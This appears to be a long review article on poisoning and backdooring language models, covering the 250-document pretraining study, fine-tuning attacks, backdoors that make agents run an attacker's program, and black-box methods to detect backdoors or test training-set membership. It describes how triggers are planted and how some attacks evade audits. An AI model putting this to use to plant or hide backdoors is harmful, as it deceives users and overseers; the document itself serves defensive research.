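The charts in Anthropic's account of the study support "near-constant" rather than "constant". With 500 documents, the curves for all four model sizes rose together and ended between about 355 and 460. With 250, the smallest model's curve rose last and reached only about 240, while the others ended above 400. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so their 100-document runs may have ended just before the backdoor started working. The study included no runs with between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could be well below 250.

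The half-size and double-size datasets provide the clearest comparison, because only the amount of clean text changes. The 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many.

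The 2024 results, when converted into tokens, agree surprisingly well with those of the 2025 study. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked clearly at a million poisoned tokens but not at 100,000. In the 2025 study, it worked at 420,000 tokens and failed at 168,000.

### A backdoor that changes the language

Planting a coherent behaviour might be harder than making a model break down into gibberish, so the team tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open family of models published with saved copies from many points in training.

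The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. Across shares from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language at similar rates. Each example was less effective when many were in the same batch, the set of texts used for one adjustment of the model's weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but they did not establish this.

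They also poisoned copies of the model saved about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through its original training. At the same learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights), all three learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,000 poisoned examples at 1,024 sequences per batch. The packing probably explains much of the difference from 250, but the gap still shows that 250 is a result for one backdoor under one set of conditions, not a general threshold.

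The team then trained poisoned models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. All the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at the start, and they weakened slowly and at different speeds. The researchers had only three mixtures to compare, so they declined to say what makes a backdoor last. In a separate run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took much longer than the one before.

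Clean text mixed in with the poison therefore makes little difference to whether the model learns the backdoor, but training on clean text afterwards can gradually remove it.

### Poisoning through a hosted fine-tuning service

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

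The researchers then repeated the experiment through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only commercial hosted model in the study. They also planted the language-switching backdoor, which needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. In the simple formula that best fitted these runs, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so a hundredfold increase in data would require only about five more. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well.

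The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Across the learning rates the researchers tried, the number of examples needed for 80% success went from 20 to 90. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. The researchers could not find out why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how its service trains models. The cause might have been the model's size, the learning rate or a training method that adjusts only some of the weights.

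A backdoor planted through such a service exists only in the customer's own copy of the model. A malicious customer would hardly need a backdoor, since Qi and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The more likely victim is an honest customer who buys training examples from a contractor, and a low percentage of bad examples should not reassure that customer much.

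### Later evidence on numbers and shares

The training experiments by Graf and colleagues offer an independent check, although they were not designed as one. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how much more often a poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. They set the poison as a share of the data, but each model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated.

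| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

After pretraining with about the same number of poisoned tokens, the small and large models shifted by similar amounts, even though the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. This fits the finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents, here for a preference with no trigger. The larger model lost most of the effect in fine-tuning (last column), which is less favourable to the attacker.

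Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data during fine-tuning can even strengthen a backdoor. They used 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answer in German when a trigger was present. The model never did so when trained on those examples alone. When the researchers added 100,000 similar examples without the trigger, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which one calls for German until the clean examples show that the task alone doesn't. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. A batch of training data may therefore look harmless when screened in a test run on its own and still produce a backdoor once it joins the full dataset.

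The poisoned share of the training data still matters for other kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied corrupted text that plants no backdoor and found that the harm to a model's general quality grows as a power of that share.

### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. In a small simulation of post-training, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching backdoor to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero on Pythia. But these examples directly corrected the planted behaviour, and a real provider would have to guess what to correct. Providers do train against harmful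 answers, which may be why the backdoor that produced them disappeared in the 2024 study, but they have less reason to train against gibberish or sudden German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This post-training included example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. They ran the agent on each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

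When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. When someone had to insert the trigger into text the agent reads, the backdoor succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Models trained on clean data never issued the command.

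A backdoor from pretraining can survive full post-training, but the result for small amounts of poison is much weaker. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 used in the 2025 study, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. Those short documents totaled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to plant a backdoor that produces gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model. The 1.4% also comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so chance clearly affects the result. The 2025 study does not show that 250 documents can hijack a finished agent.

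Other experiments from 2026 planted the backdoor in fine-tuning and then continued with clean training, and the results differed by method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that training on clean examples greatly reduced a backdoor in software-engineering agents, but that later reinforcement learning could preserve or increase what remained. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) likewise reports that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak backdoor. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents, so a backdoor that looks negligible halfway through post-training may become stronger by the end.

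### Models larger than 13 billion parameters

The newer pretraining experiments used smaller models than the 2025 study and found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became more effective as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning, about 40% at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million and above. The experiments also differed in the planted behaviours and the later training, so either trend might hold at commercial scale. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of documents will hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

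Training length is another gap in the evidence, and it gets less attention. In the 2025 study, no model was trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which they note is about 5% of a full OLMo run. A full run is therefore about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. The flat results between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter give the hypothesis some support, but they cover only a small part of that range.

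AI companies could settle much of this themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors, in different amounts, in their large training runs and check which remain at the end.

### Getting the documents into a training set

In all these experiments the researchers put the poisoned text into the data themselves. Anthropic argues that this step was always the attacker's main difficulty, and that the 250-document result therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

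Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it is to get text into a training dataset through the comment sections of ordinary websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated adding comments instead of posting them on live sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. When they inserted text there, 71.9% of it survived the conversion of the web page into plain text. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the language and quality filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. At that rate, getting 250 pages into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

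I would treat this as an optimistic estimate from the attacker's point of view.

The inserted comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them would hold only a few per cent as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 study, and nobody has shown that so little text is enough. Websites may block automated posting in ways that can't be seen from an archived page, and commercial developers may filter differently. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so the backdoor in the 2025 study might not have survived it.

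Other ways to poison training data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. Such datasets list web addresses instead of storing the files, so the content can change between the listing and the download. A text dataset that stores its own copies doesn't have that weakness.

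Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, since the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect the data and the model. Hu and colleagues are less hopeful about inspecting the data, because when so little poison is enough, a filter has to catch nearly all of it. They put more trust in checking an agent's commands before they run.

Public evidence of real attacks is harder to assess than the experiments. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make commercial models useless, which establishes a motive but doesn't show that they have had any effect. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat the supply chain as a practical concern and discuss how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run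 malicious code. A successful attack on a hosted model could also go unnoticed until someone used the trigger.

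## Looking for a planted backdoor from outside

Suppose a hospital pays a contractor for a language model that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The contractor fine-tunes the model and hosts it, so the hospital can only send messages and read the answers. Some of the training examples came from a third party, and fewer than a hundred poisoned ones can be enough to plant a backdoor. The hospital wants to check the model before relying on it, but nobody there knows what the trigger might be or what the model would do in response.

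### Why random prompts rarely find the trigger

The obvious check is to send the model many ordinary messages and look for strange answers. If a fraction p of such messages contains the trigger, the chance of meeting it at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a trigger appears in one message in a million, 10,000 messages give about a 1% chance of finding the backdoor. A million messages raise the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% takes about three million. These figures assume that the trigger works every time and that somebody notices the result.

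Few testers send that many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion prompts a day, a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million would come up about a thousand times.

The value of p also depends on where the prompts come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define the probability of a behaviour only relative to a stated distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading their figures as rates in real use. With a backdoor, the rate in a test and the rate in real use can be extremely different, because an attacker can choose a phrase that patients never write and then send it on purpose. The hospital's test messages may never contain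 the trigger, even if every message from the attacker does.

Statistical methods can estimate how often a model produces rare behaviour from relatively few tests. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the most likely ones to much larger numbers of prompts. Eshra and colleagues start from random prompts and move in stages towards those that produce more extreme answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model writes excessively long answers, and they tried this on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as open models. Fairly long answers show where to look for very long ones, but a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger produces no intermediate results to guide the search.

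Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that incomplete or corrupted versions of a backdoor's trigger often still work, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. In such a model, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary once instead of every possible sequence of tokens. The tester would still have to recognise the planted behaviour, and couldn't know beforehand whether a single token would activate this particular backdoor.

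### Drawing the trigger out of the model

Language models memorise some of their training text, and Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate. But the scanner needs the model files, so the hospital couldn't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

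How much a model leaks varies widely. *Localize-and-Detect* ran the same scanner on four models with known triggers. The trigger appeared in more than half of 510 generated samples for two of the models and in none for the other two, although the backdoors in those two worked every time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and its text would not have activated it.

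Someone who has the weights and a trusted reference model may not need to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that the difference between the two sets of weights often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The paper also found that an attacker who knows about the test can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

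A tester with text-only access can still look for a backdoor by feeding each of the model's answers back to it as the next prompt. Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested this method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, starting from an ordinary prompt and continuing for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data, and so towards the trigger. They tried twenty starting prompts on each of six backdoored open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. The loop exposed one in 23 combinations, covering five of the six models, with two false alarms.

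The hospital could run this test cheaply. But Hasan and Hossain designed their backdoors to produce openly malicious text, which a tester can recognise on sight. If the hospital's model marked an urgent message as routine, the answer would look like any other.

### Checking the model's explanations

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, August 2026) presents a method that screens each input as it arrives, so the auditor doesn't have to find the trigger before an attacker uses it. The method applies to language models used as classifiers, for jobs such as moderating posts or sorting support requests. The service must return a short explanation with each label, but the auditor needs no probabilities, weights or training data.

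The idea is that a trigger can force the wrong label without supplying a reason for it. Suppose a film review reads "The plot is thin and the jokes fall flat." A model working normally labels it negative and might explain this with "Thin plot and flat jokes." If a trigger forces the label "positive", the model might write "A charming and moving film", which has no basis in the review. Liu and Zou turn this mismatch into a score:

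drift = 1 − max(word overlap, clause similarity).

Word overlap is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the input. Clause similarity is the explanation's highest similarity to any single clause of the input, with distinctive words given more weight. In the invented example, the first explanation has a drift of 0 and the second a drift of 1.

Explanations for clean inputs also drift somewhat, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor runs the classifier on 256 examples known to be clean, groups the scores by the label the model gave, and sets each label's threshold so that about 5% of the clean examples with that label score above it. A human reviewer then checks any input that scores above the threshold for its label.

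Liu and Zou tested this on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned with 10% poisoned data. They used five datasets, covering film reviews, question types, toxic comments and news topics, and four kinds of trigger, which gave 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. Before screening, at least 98.7% of the triggered inputs got the attacker's label in every combination. After screening, at most 1.9% got that label undetected in 37 of the 40. The other three combinations all used Qwen on news topics, and in the worst one half of the attacks got through. The same kind of trigger got through only 1% of the time with Mistral, so the method depends on the explanations a particular model produces.

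At most 3.7% of clean inputs triggered false alarms, but that figure is probably too low. According to the reproducibility notes, the thresholds for these comparisons were set on the same clean examples used to count false alarms, so the rate could not exceed 5%. A smaller run took its thresholds from the separate 256 examples, as a real auditor would have to, and the rate reached 7%.

Even at 3%, if 10 of the hospital's next 100,000 messages contained a trigger, the staff would have to read about 3,000 innocent messages to catch them. Liu and Zou therefore recommend using the score to choose which inputs humans should review, not to block inputs automatically.

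The test works much less well when the attacker expects it and also trains the model to give plausible explanations. Liu and Zou tried this on news topics with Qwen. At a threshold that rejected 10% of clean inputs, between 69% and 92% of attacks passed. They then added a second stage, which asks the model to quote its evidence and checks whether it gives the same label to the quotations alone and to separate parts of the text. This took up to twelve calls per input and still let 46% to 63% of attacks through. The second stage is fundamentally weak because it uses the suspect model to check its own output, and a quotation may contain the trigger.

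### Comparing the model with its base

An auditor who can also query the base model the contractor started from can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Localize-and-Detect*, published in October 2026, uses this comparison to find poisoning tied to a whole task. For example, the model might be trained to mention a certain name whenever somebody asks for a short poem. The request for a poem is the trigger, so no special phrase is needed. This makes the search far easier, because an auditor can list kinds of task but not every possible phrase.

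The audit has two stages. The first covers 141 candidate tasks, each with up to 30 prompts. The base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens for each prompt, and both models then read the same prompt and continuation. At every position the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token. If the models assign probabilities p and q, and m is the average of the two, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

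JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p(i) log(p(i)/m(i)) + ½ Σ q(i) log(q(i)/m(i)), summed over all tokens i.

The divergence is 0 when the two models assign identical probabilities and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when they have no possible token in common. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.10. The auditor averages these values for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

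A large difference doesn't prove poisoning, since fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model. In the second stage, each model generates up to 90 responses for each of the three tasks. The auditor searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never occur in the base model's. If one appears in at least 60% of the responses, the auditor reports poisoning and names the task.

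The researchers trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 108 of a similarly sized Qwen model, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result of the audit | Poisoned Llama models | Poisoned Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning reported, correct task | 56 | 61 |
| Poisoning reported, wrong task | 1 | 20 |
| No poisoning reported | 51 | 27 |

Many of the missed attacks were weak. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the poisoned task, and the audit named the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama attacks that met this standard. But 60% is also the audit's detection threshold, so this definition of success favours the method. The audit identified only 11 of the 55 Llama attacks below the cutoff, and some attacks below it would still matter, since a customer would surely object to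 a model that promoted a product in 40% of its answers.

The audit wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries, which was harmless but new. With only 30 models, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. Of the 20 wrong answers for Qwen, 19 named the same summarising task, so the audit may have flagged some of those models for a harmless habit rather than for the poison.

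Narrowing the list to three tasks is essential. When the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task gives a harmless phrase another chance to pass the threshold. Yet a list of three can be too short for a model with varied training. In a test with 12 poisoned models, the audit named the right task for 8 when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but for only 1 when they came from 100. Keeping ten tasks brought the count back to 8, but it also caused a false alarm on a clean model trained on 20 tasks. An outside auditor wouldn't know how many tasks to keep.

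The wording of the prompts also matters. The candidate prompts used the same instructions as the poisoned examples, which is a generous assumption. When the researchers paraphrased them, correct reports for the Llama models fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

The researchers also built 12 attacks to evade the second stage. Ten fell below the 60% mark, and the audit caught the other two. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because most of the attacks failed on their own and they were designed before the detection rule was final. In an earlier test with three models, two attacks remained successful and the audit missed one of them.

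Access to the weights would not have helped much. Comparing the two models' internal states put the poisoned task among the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing token probabilities did so for 73. Internal states did better only when the researchers also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, which a customer is unlikely to have.

### What the hospital would need

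For the explanation test, the hospital needs a few hundred messages that it knows are clean and a service that gives reasons. The hospital probably has such messages from before the model existed. A customer with a new kind of task would have more trouble getting clean examples. Liu and Zou do not claim that the method works for open-ended writing.

The comparison requires more, because the contractor would have to disclose the base model and the hospital would have to be able to query it. If the base is an open model, the hospital can run its own copy, but it still needs token probabilities from the contractor's version. In the experiments, the five highest probabilities at each position worked as well as the full list. However, both models must score a text the auditor supplies, which some APIs don't allow.

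The hospital's list would also need to include the poisoned task. The hospital ordered a model to sort messages, but the poisoned examples may concern another task, such as drafting replies. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean.

### What an auditor can say after a clean result

Published black-box audits have also missed hidden behaviour with a narrow target, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

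Random testing can put an upper limit on how often the planted behaviour appears. If 10,000 independent prompts produce no sign of it, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would produce it. (In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts.) That limit is still 300 times the rate of a one-in-a-million trigger. It applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts, and to behaviour the auditor would have recognised.

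A clean result from a method with known error rates can change the estimated chance of poisoning, but how much depends on the method's assumptions. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has task-level poisoning like that in the Llama experiments. If the poisoned task is on the auditor's list, a clean result from *Localize-and-Detect* lowers the chance to about 5%. If the task is missing from the list, the chance falls only to 9.6%. The auditor cannot tell from the result which case applies.

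The report should therefore state which prompts or tasks the auditor tried, what behaviour would have counted as a finding, and how often the same method catches backdoors that researchers planted. It could then say that the auditor found no backdoor of the kinds tested, but not that the model has none. It should also give the model's version and the test date, because the contractor could retrain the model the following week on a new batch of purchased examples.

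## Membership tests that compare old texts with new ones

The novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book has the exact text to test, whereas the hospital doesn't know what a trigger in its model would look like. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so the obvious approach is to measure how predictable her book is to the model. The simplest membership score is the text's average logprob, which is the negative logarithm of its perplexity. A score closer to zero means the text is more predictable.

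A predictable text, such as a standard copyright notice, will score high even if that copy was never in the data, and a poem that was in the data may score low. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the simple score with four refinements. One adjusts for how much the text compresses, since repetitive text compresses well. Another subtracts the score that a second model gives to the same text. The neighbourhood attack compares the text's score with the scores of slightly altered copies, and Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens. All of these methods need token probabilities.

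### Why WikiMIA misleads

In 2023 Weijia Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a benchmark for testing such scores without help from the model's developer. It consists of Wikipedia pages about events. Pages from before 2017 count as members, because developers almost always train on Wikipedia. Pages from 2023 onwards count as non-members for any model that finished training before then. Other researchers adopted the idea quickly. In *SoK*, a 2024 review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues identified at least ten new attacks that relied on WikiMIA or on similar datasets assembled after the models came out.

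The problem is that old and new pages differ in ways unrelated to training. A page about an event in 2023 usually mentions the year, so anyone can tell it is new without using a model. Statisticians call such a difference between two sets a distribution shift.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much this matters using "blind" tests, which don't consult a model. The first test classified a WikiMIA text as a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. It identified 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack, which did consult a model. The second test, a simple classifier trained on word counts from 80% of the texts, identified 94.7% of members in the remaining 20%.

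They repeated the exercise on seven other datasets and beat the best reported attack every time. The table gives a selection.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
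| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last margin is too small to mean much by itself, but it comes from a dataset whose designers had tried hard to remove the shift. Its members were papers from February 2023 and its non-members papers from March 2023. Terms connected with two events that March, the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the deadline for a large computer vision conference, were about 25 times as common in the March papers. The Gutenberg dataset also had a shift, even though all its books first appeared between 1850 and 1910. The website had added the non-members later, after changing the ending of certain links from ".htm" to ".html", and the classifier could use details like that.

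Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently, in a preprint released the same week. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". It scored 0.94 on BookMIA, 0.69 on a set of arXiv papers, 0.61 on Stack Exchange posts and 0.60 on arXiv abstracts, which rarely contain dates. It was almost perfect on the Gutenberg books, and cutting the first and last tenth of each book, where the website's standard text appears, lowered its AUC only to 0.89. These figures are lower limits on the shift, since a better classifier might find differences that word counts miss.

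If a blind baseline, which never queries the model, can score high on a benchmark by noticing dates, then an attack's high score on that benchmark is no evidence that it detects membership. The baseline's result doesn't prove that the attack also relies on dates. To find out what the attack responds to, researchers need to test it on members and non-members that differ only in membership.

### Tests on texts from the same source

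Duan and colleagues had such texts, because the Pile, a public training dataset, comes with a held-out portion selected at random. They tested their five scores on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the rest. Across seven kinds of text, no score reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub.

They then replaced the held-out Wikipedia pages with pages written from August 2023 onwards, without changing the model or the scoring methods. For the largest model, the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for the simple score and from 0.58 to 0.80 for the score using a second model. This is the most direct evidence that a gap in time can produce the success reported on WikiMIA.

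Membership tests do poorly on matched texts partly because a large model typically sees each text about once, among billions of others. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had gone through their data several times, the AUC rose with the number of passes. Another reason is that held-out text isn't entirely new. On average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out GitHub files also occurred in the training data. The scores can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. The researchers changed one random token in each of a set of members and set the threshold so that 10% of real non-members were classified as members. Under 1% of the altered members were classified as members, although anyone worried about a leak would regard them as the same text.

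Duan and colleagues released their texts as a benchmark called MIMIR, in more than one version. The milder version drops a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data, while the strict version drops it if more than 20% of its seven-word sequences do. Strict filtering makes the attacks look much better. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it raised the AUC of Min-K% on biomedical papers from 0.51 to 0.79.

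However, strict filtering brings back a distribution shift, because it removes ordinary texts from one side only. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, give the example of two rare documents that duplicate each other. Deduplication would remove one if both were in the training portion, but both would survive in the held-out portion, because the filter compares held-out texts only with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that their word-count classifier was close to guessing on the mild version of MIMIR, except on GitHub, but had an AUC as high as 0.86 on the strict version. They then tried eleven variants of existing attacks on the mild version, leaving out GitHub, and none did much better than chance. Attacks designed for whole documents also performed near chance on arXiv papers from the Pile.

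Wang and colleagues avoided filtering by using Pythia's saved copies and the published order of its shuffled training data. At step 97,000, texts the model had already been trained on were members and texts still to come were non-members, so the shuffle alone determined the split. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as did six published attacks tested on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

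Attacks did somewhat better on the newest benchmark. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members of the open OLMo 2 training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier got an average AUC of 0.50. The best of 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples, the old method based on compression, averaged 0.68 overall but only 0.59 on pretraining data. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect and raised the average. Deliberately mismatching the two sets changed AUCs by as much as 0.42. The non-members had passed an overlap filter, so some of the 0.68 may reflect whether the model had seen fragments rather than whole texts. Still, full token probabilities do seem to carry a real signal for some kinds of text, though a weak one for most.

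### Estimating hidden probabilities by sampling

None of this helps the novelist directly, because the best-known hosted models don't return the probabilities these scores require. Two methods published in 2026 try to work without returned probabilities. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduced SimMIA in January, and *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* introduced WPMIA in September.

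Both methods use repeated sampling. The tester gives the model the opening of a text several times and records the next word it produces each time. If the real next word comes up in 3 samples out of 10, its estimated probability is 0.3. The tester then adds the real next word to the opening and repeats the process. An earlier method, SaMIA, asked for long continuations and compared them with the original. Those continuations drift from the original because, after a few words, the model is continuing its own text.

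With only ten samples, most rare words would get an estimated probability of zero. Both methods therefore give partial credit for words with similar meanings. If the real word is "film", the answer "movie" gets some credit and "river" very little. SimMIA averages these similarities directly. WPMIA converts them into an estimated probability for each word and averages the logarithms, which approximates the simple score at the start of this section.

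By itself the estimate is a poor test. On WikiMIA, with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 100 samples per word, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.62. WPMIA gets to about 0.85 by measuring each text three times: alone, after a series of texts believed to be non-members, and after a series believed to be members. If L is the estimated average logprob in each case, the score is

score = (L(after non-members) − L(after members)) / L(alone).

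In an invented example, a text has an L of −3.0 alone, −3.4 after non-members and −2.8 after members. Its score is (−3.4 + 2.8) / −3.0, or 0.2. A text that becomes more predictable after the non-members gets a lower score, which counts as evidence against membership. SimMIA makes a similar comparison but adds only non-members as context.

### Results on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5

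WikiMIA is too old for these models because their training data may include pages from 2023. Yi and Li therefore built WikiMIA-25. Its members are Wikipedia events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are events added between March and September 2025. To save money, both teams used 120 texts of each kind, cut to 32 words, and took only ten samples per word. Even so, WPMIA needed about 240,000 requests per model, which cost $78 for Gemini, $241 for Claude and $267 for GPT-5-Chat.

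| Model | SimMIA, as Yi and Li reported it | SimMIA, rerun for the WPMIA paper | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | AUC 0.76, TPR 21.2% | AUC 0.83, TPR 37.2% | AUC 0.91, TPR 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AUC 0.75, TPR 29.2% | AUC 0.74, TPR 28.5% | AUC 0.78, TPR 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AUC 0.87, TPR 51.3% | AUC 0.61, TPR 6.2% | AUC 0.66, TPR 22.1% |

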